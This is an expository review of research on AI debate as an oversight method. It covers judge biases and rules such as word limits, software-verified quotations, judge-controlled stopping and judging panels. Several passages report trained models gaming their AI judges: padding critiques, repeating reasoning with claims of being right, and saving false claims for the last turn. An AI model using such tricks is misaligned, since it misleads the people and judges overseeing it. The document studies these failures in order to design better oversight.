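The best evidence that training can produce padding comes from the Google DeepMind team's preliminary experiments, in which Bob's critiques had no word limit. The critiques grew much longer, although nobody had told Bob to be verbose, and he soon won on almost every problem. The researchers attribute this to the judge's bias towards longer answers. They also report that Alice's accuracy collapsed. The team introduced the word limits because of this result and thinks models will probably learn to exploit the judge without some such restriction.

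The researchers give no figures for the length of these critiques and don't describe their content. Bob may have repeated himself, which would be padding, or raised more and more objections, which would be flooding. Some of the extra text may have been useful explanation. In the main experiments, Bob's standard instructions told him to make a single decisive point, so those experiments were a poor test for flooding.

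Alice's solutions had no word limit, and one published example is clearly padded. Alice, trained without Bob, wrongly answered 128 to a counting problem. She then repeated the same reasoning several times, partly by imagining that Bob and the judge approved of it, and added that the derivation was easy and that she was right. The judge accepted the solution. Late in this training, nearly all her solutions contained such remarks. She did not develop the habit when she trained with Bob, so having an opponent removed one source of padding, though it may have added another in the preliminary experiments.

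The repetitive consultant from 2024 is a milder example, since its second speech added almost no new quotations. Wen and colleagues describe an older case that didn't involve debate, a 2023 experiment by Singhal and colleagues. A model learned from a reward based on people's upvotes on question-and-answer websites, and its responses became longer and worse.

Models have therefore learned in training to pad without being told to, but the immediate judge in these cases was an AI model. Padding learned this way might help a model little with human judges, since Liu and colleagues found no significant effect of verbosity alone.

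On flooding, none of these experiments reports how many separate claims the models made at different stages of training. The Qwen researchers have published some transcripts from several stages, so someone could make a first count without another training run.

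## Debate rules that reduce the judge's burden

Google DeepMind imposed a word limit to stop its critic from writing longer and longer critiques. A limit like this protects the judge no matter what tricks the debaters have learned. Cross-examination saves the judge more reading, but it works only if a debater can locate the faulty step. Researchers have also tried rules that require less of the debaters, though most of these limit the honest side in some way.

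### Word limits

A word limit ensures that the judge can finish reading, but its main purpose is to stop debaters from winning by padding their arguments. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Akbir Khan and colleagues, showed why AI judges need one. In a tournament where AI debaters aimed for 100, 200 or 300 words per argument, the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, favoured the longer arguments. The researchers had also tried improving arguments by having another model criticise the drafts. This raised the win rate but made the arguments much longer, so they could not tell whether the arguments were any better. They then had their software reject arguments outside 70 to 150 words.

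Two experiments with human judges used word limits throughout. In both, the debaters could read a science fiction story that the judge could not see.

| | Michael and colleagues (human debaters) | Khan and colleagues (AI debaters) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per turn in debate | 750 characters, about 125 words | 150 words |
| Limit per turn in consultancy | 1,500 characters, about 250 words | 300 words |
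| Rounds in debate and consultancy | 2.7 and 4.0 on average | 3 and 3 |
| Judges' accuracy with debate | 84% | 88% |
| Judges' accuracy with consultancy | 74% | 78% |

Consultants had twice each debater's character limit because they had no opponent to fill the other half of each round, so debate's advantage did not come from giving the judge more to read. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reports that debates were 68% as long as consultancies, but this seems to be a count of rounds. Debates used more of the allowance in each round (1,319 of 1,500 characters, compared with 1,004 for consultancies), so they were about 89% as long in characters. That saves an average reader only about 20 seconds.

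Judging a transcript takes much longer than reading it. Khan and colleagues' judges spent over 1,000 hours on 6,476 judgements, or about nine minutes each. An average reader needs less than four minutes to read a 900-word transcript. The total covers both debates and consultancies, so it doesn't show which was quicker to judge.

These experiments show that judges can do well with short transcripts, but not that the limits made the judges accurate. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as the debater under the same limits, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 also repeated itself more than human debaters did. In debates, 35% of the material it quoted had already appeared, compared with 3% for humans. A word limit restricts how much a debater can pad, but doesn't prevent padding.

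In one experiment by Khan and colleagues, human judges read arguments of either 80 to 110 words or 300 to 350. Across all their experiments with GPT-4 debaters and fixed transcripts, human judges were right in 86% to 92% of debates, even though word limits, models and prompts varied. Argument length probably has little effect on accuracy within this range, although each experiment used different questions.

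In a survey of 16 of the judges, 56% said that longer arguments were easier to judge and 38% said that length made no difference. The survey took place before the researchers enforced any word limit, so "longer" had no fixed meaning. Judges may also have liked longer arguments because they contained more evidence, or just because they sounded more complete.

### How short is too short?

Carro and colleagues gave each side only three turns of up to 100 words, and their judges still became more accurate after debate. Brief debates can therefore help people. But the experiment had no version with longer turns, so we can't tell whether brevity was the reason.

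The improvement is also weaker evidence than it looks. The group that read debates started at 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing, while the consultancy group started at 51.3%. The debate group's accuracy would therefore have risen to about 50% even if the debates had only confused people into choosing at random. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged debates and 80 judged consultancies. With groups this small, the debate group's final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly above chance, and the nine-point gap between the groups' final accuracies is only slightly larger than its standard error.

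Very short turns can put the honest debater at a disadvantage. Michael and colleagues tried several character limits in a pilot and settled on 750 per turn because shorter turns sometimes left too little room for a coherent and complete argument. When the limit was higher, debaters did not always use the extra space.

In the holiday debate, suppose Bob says: "Flights to Bali cost less than flights to Alaska." This takes nine words. Alice knows that it is misleading and answers:

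"The $600 Bali fare excludes luggage and only covers the flight to Jakarta. A suitcase costs $90 each way and the connecting flight to Bali costs $160 return, which brings the total to $940. The $850 Alaska fare includes a suitcase and needs no connection."

Her answer takes 39 words, and the judge needs all the figures to follow it.

| Word limit | Words Bob has left after his claim | Words Alice has left after her rebuttal |
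|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21 | None (she is 9 words short) |
| 50 | 41 | 11 |
| 100 | 91 | 61 |
| 150 | 141 | 111 |

With 30 words, Alice can only assert that the total cost is higher, so the judge must choose between two unsupported statements. With 50 words, she can finish her rebuttal but has almost no words left to argue for Alaska. Bob's advantage is always 30 words, which matters much less when each side has 150.

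A longer word limit helps Alice answer one claim that is awkward to refute, but it doesn't help her catch up when Bob is flooding, because he fills the extra space with more claims. A limit on the number of claims would help against flooding. Debate organisers could combine the two limits, for example by allowing two claims per turn and 150 words to argue them.

A tight length limit generally favours whoever has the simpler story, and on questions that people find hard to judge, the simpler story is often wrong. Sometimes, though, the dishonest side needs more room. If Alice says that the Bali fare excludes luggage, a dishonest Bob may need a long and complicated story to explain it away.

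### Quotations that software has checked

Debaters can still invent evidence under a word limit. A judge can't detect this without access to the source, and may not have time to check even with access. Software can check quotations instantly. In Khan and colleagues' system, debaters marked their quotations, and a program searched the story for an exact match, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The transcript then labelled each quotation as verified or unverified. Michael and colleagues' website highlighted verified quotations in yellow and also listed them beside the debate in the order they appeared in the story, so judges did not have to remember how the quotations fitted together.

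With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, Khan and colleagues found that accuracy was highest when debaters could present only quotations, lower when they could also argue, and lowest when they could argue but not quote. Arguments evidently helped the dishonest debater more than the honest one. The researchers still allowed arguments in their main experiments because people find debates with arguments more natural to read. In the survey, 81% of the human judges said they relied mostly on quotations. In the single-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues, snippets from the story also improved accuracy, but arguments did not.

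The program confirms only that the words are in the story, so a dishonest debater can still quote them out of context. If the question is whether the narrator trusts the captain, the dishonest debater can quote "I trusted the captain", and the program will mark it as verified. The full sentence is "I trusted the captain until I found the second logbook." The honest debater has to quote all ten words to correct a four-word quotation. A limit on quotations, such as Michael and colleagues' 250 characters per turn, can therefore hurt the honest side in the same way as a limit on words.

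The rule also favours answers that a single line can support. Of the mistaken verdicts in Khan and colleagues' debates, 26% involved a correct answer that was difficult to demonstrate with quotations, and 14% involved one that readers had to infer, as they would if a story might show that a character is lonely without using the word. Exact matching also gives an honest debater who gets one word wrong the same label as a dishonest one who makes up a whole paragraph.

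AI judges sometimes believed quotations labeled as unverified, even though their instructions told them not to. The method also needs a text that everyone trusts. If the question is whether a new drug is safe, software could confirm that a sentence appears in a published trial, but not that the trial was sound.

### Letting the judge decide when to stop

A fixed length wastes time when the answer is obvious after one round, and may be too short when it isn't. Michael and colleagues let the judge end the debate at any point but charged for continuing. The judge's score was

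log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Judges earned an hourly wage whatever their score, and the score affected only their position on a leaderboard.

A nearly certain judge needs only a small gain in confidence to offset the penalty for another round. At 90% confidence, the judge has to expect to reach 92%, whereas an undecided judge at 50% has to expect to reach about 63%. This is because the logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so the last few percentage points of confidence raise the expected score more than the first few do.

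A judge who immediately answered "50%" and stopped would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 with human debates and −1.24 with human consultancies, so by this measure only the debates were worth the judges' time.

The judge's freedom to continue also means that debaters don't know which turn will be their last. They therefore can't safely save a false claim for the end, as the critic trained on Qwen learned to do. In the pilot, Michael and colleagues let the debaters agree when to stop, but those debates often ended too early because the honest debater overestimated how convincing their case already was.

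Judges also stopped too early. Of about 24 debates they got wrong, six ended after a single round, in which each side wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's. Another two ended as soon as the judge changed sides, before the losing debater could respond. In all eight, the honest debater may have had a good rebuttal that the judge never saw. If one more round had corrected all eight mistakes, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 90%. This is an upper limit, since some of these judges would still have been wrong. Judges may also have reached many correct verdicts after one round.

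Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round after the opening statements and whenever the judge changes their mind. This would keep most of the benefit of letting the judge end the debate early while guaranteeing the honest side a reply. Khan and colleagues chose three fixed rounds, partly to prevent early endings. In their survey, no judge reported usually deciding after the first round, and 44% would have liked more than three rounds.

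### Fewer rounds

Some experiments with AI judges suggest that later rounds add little. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal reported one such experiment in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026). One model, the proposer, gave a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution and explained why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

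In the shorter version of the debate, the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement. The full debate added two more rounds of argument between the proposer and critic. Removing those rounds did not measurably change the judge's performance, so one independent critique provided nearly all the benefit of debate and gave the judge less to read. Where debate helped, it did so mostly by reducing the judge's false positive rate, which was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than with consultancy.

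The shorter version is essentially critique-assisted review with an AI in place of the human reviewer. The proposer loses the chance to answer the critic, which would hurt an honest proposer most when the critic is dishonest. The experiment was unlikely to reveal that harm because the critic had no assigned side and could agree with a correct solution. A critic rewarded for winning has a reason to attack correct solutions too, and in the Google DeepMind experiment described earlier, letting the first debater reply was valuable when the judge was weak. Elasky and colleagues did not study training and do not claim that rebuttals are useless there.

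Khan and colleagues' results with AI judges are consistent with this. When they extended debates to as many as six rounds, GPT-4 Turbo became no more accurate, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker judge, became clearly less accurate after the second round. The weaker judge may have lost track of the long transcripts. But the honest debaters also often repeated old quotations or chose poor ones, so the later rounds may have contained little worth reading.

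Cutting a 900-word debate from three rounds to one would save a human judge who reads at average speed two and a half minutes. However, the mistakes that Michael and colleagues' judges made after one round are a reason for caution. Two rounds may be a reasonable compromise because each side can answer the other's opening, but a false claim in the second round would still go unanswered.

### Several judges

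A panel of judges can reduce random error. Khan and colleagues had four to eight people judge each question and pooled their verdicts. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. These figures come from only 47 questions. Six judges at nine minutes each would also spend a combined total of almost an hour on every debate.

Carro and colleagues also pooled the verdicts of people who had judged the same debate. With weighted voting, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result of any method they tried with human judges. Most of that rise came from the debate itself. After reading the debates, individuals were right 61.3% of the time, so weighted voting added about four points and ordinary voting about one. The percentages imply 72 groups. Weighted voting gave the right answer in 47 and ordinary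 voting in 45, too small a difference to show that weighting helps.

Weighting judges' answers by confidence makes sense if confident judges are more often right. Confident judges were more often right here, with those who reported a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 answering correctly 74% of the time. But weighting would also increase the influence of any trick that makes judges confidently wrong. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, research made people more confident in both right and wrong answers.

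A panel doesn't average out weaknesses that its members share. Suppose that in 80% of debates each judge has a 75% chance of being right. In the other 20%, the dishonest debater uses a trick that lowers each judge's chance to 40%. The judges otherwise err independently, and the majority decides.

| Number of judges | Right without the trick | Right with the trick | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
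| 1 | 75% | 40% | 68% |
| 3 | 84% | 35% | 75% |
| 7 | 93% | 29% | 80% |
| 101 | Almost 100% | 2% | 80% |

Larger panels improve overall accuracy at first, but they also make the trick more reliable, which is a serious problem if the panel's verdicts serve as rewards in training. With a single judge, the dishonest debater wins 60% of the time with the trick and 25% without it, so under the simple model of training from the previous section, the odds of using the trick grow by a factor of 2.4 each round. With seven judges, the figures are 71% and 7%, and the odds grow tenfold each round because the panel removes the random errors that would have slowed the debater's learning.

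A diverse panel helps if it includes judges on whom the trick doesn't work. In a panel of three, replacing one judge with someone who is still right 75% of the time raises the panel's accuracy against the trick from 35% to 52%. It is hard to find such judges without knowing which tricks the debaters will discover.

Carro and colleagues found some support for this with AI judges, whose instructions gave them true or false beliefs about the topic. When all the judges were copies of one model, increasing the panel from three to seven made no significant difference. Discussion before the final verdict slightly reduced the accuracy of the seven-judge panels, from 50.9% to 48.1%. In these uniform panels, minority judges who were right gave up their answers more often than those who were wrong. In seven-judge panels that mixed models and personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.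 Discussion did not help human judges, whose accuracy was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after. Independent votes are therefore probably better than discussion, and they take less time.

### Checklists, breaks and test cases

Judges can overlook things even in a short debate. Michael and colleagues' judges got about 24 debates wrong. In nine of these, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater, and in four, the judge misread or misinterpreted the question. Khan and colleagues found a few cases in which the judge's explanation supported one answer but the judge selected the other.

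A checklist might catch some of these errors. Before giving a verdict, the judge could restate the question, name the best piece of evidence on each side, and say whether the other side had answered it. The wording matters because debaters will adapt to it. If the judge has to list unanswered claims, debaters benefit from making more claims than their opponents can answer. The honest debater has a better chance if the judge instead has to name the single claim that would decide the question. A checklist also takes time, and a hurried judge may fill it in after choosing an answer.

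Breaks between debates don't disadvantage the honest side, but a break during a debate could make the judge forget the earlier arguments. Evidence from other tasks is mixed on how much breaks help. A half-hour break fully restored detection in Mackworth's experiment, but breaks of similar length barely changed Danish pupils' test scores. Breaks would also do little about the low-prevalence effect, which can affect a judge who has just started.

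Test cases are debates with known answers that an organiser mixes into the judge's normal work. They can show when the other rules are failing, though they don't directly make judging easier. Comparing results from the start and end of a session would reveal tiredness. Giving judges the same debate with and without padding on the dishonest side would show whether padding biases their verdicts toward one side. If many test cases have a wrong proposed answer, judges will also see wrong answers more often, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect. The earlier research on planted targets suggests that the tests should vary, because people learn to look for the kind of flaw the organiser plants.

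The main burden of testing judges is the time it takes them. Measuring one judge's accuracy to within 10 percentage points takes about 50 test cases if the true accuracy is around 85%. At 15 to 20 minutes per debate, those cases take 12 to 17 hours. An organiser could test a group of judges using much less of their time by pooling their results, but would then learn little about any one of them.

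Test cases could also help in choosing judges. The better half of Michael and colleagues' judges were each right in at least 90% of human debates, compared with 84% for the whole group. Some of this difference is luck, because the average judge saw only about eight debates. Khan and colleagues started with 30 judges and kept 21, chosen for how well they explained their verdicts and how often they agreed with one another. Choosing judges this way works even when nobody knows the right answers. But if most of the candidates fall for the same trick, choosing those who agree will remove the few who weren't fooled.
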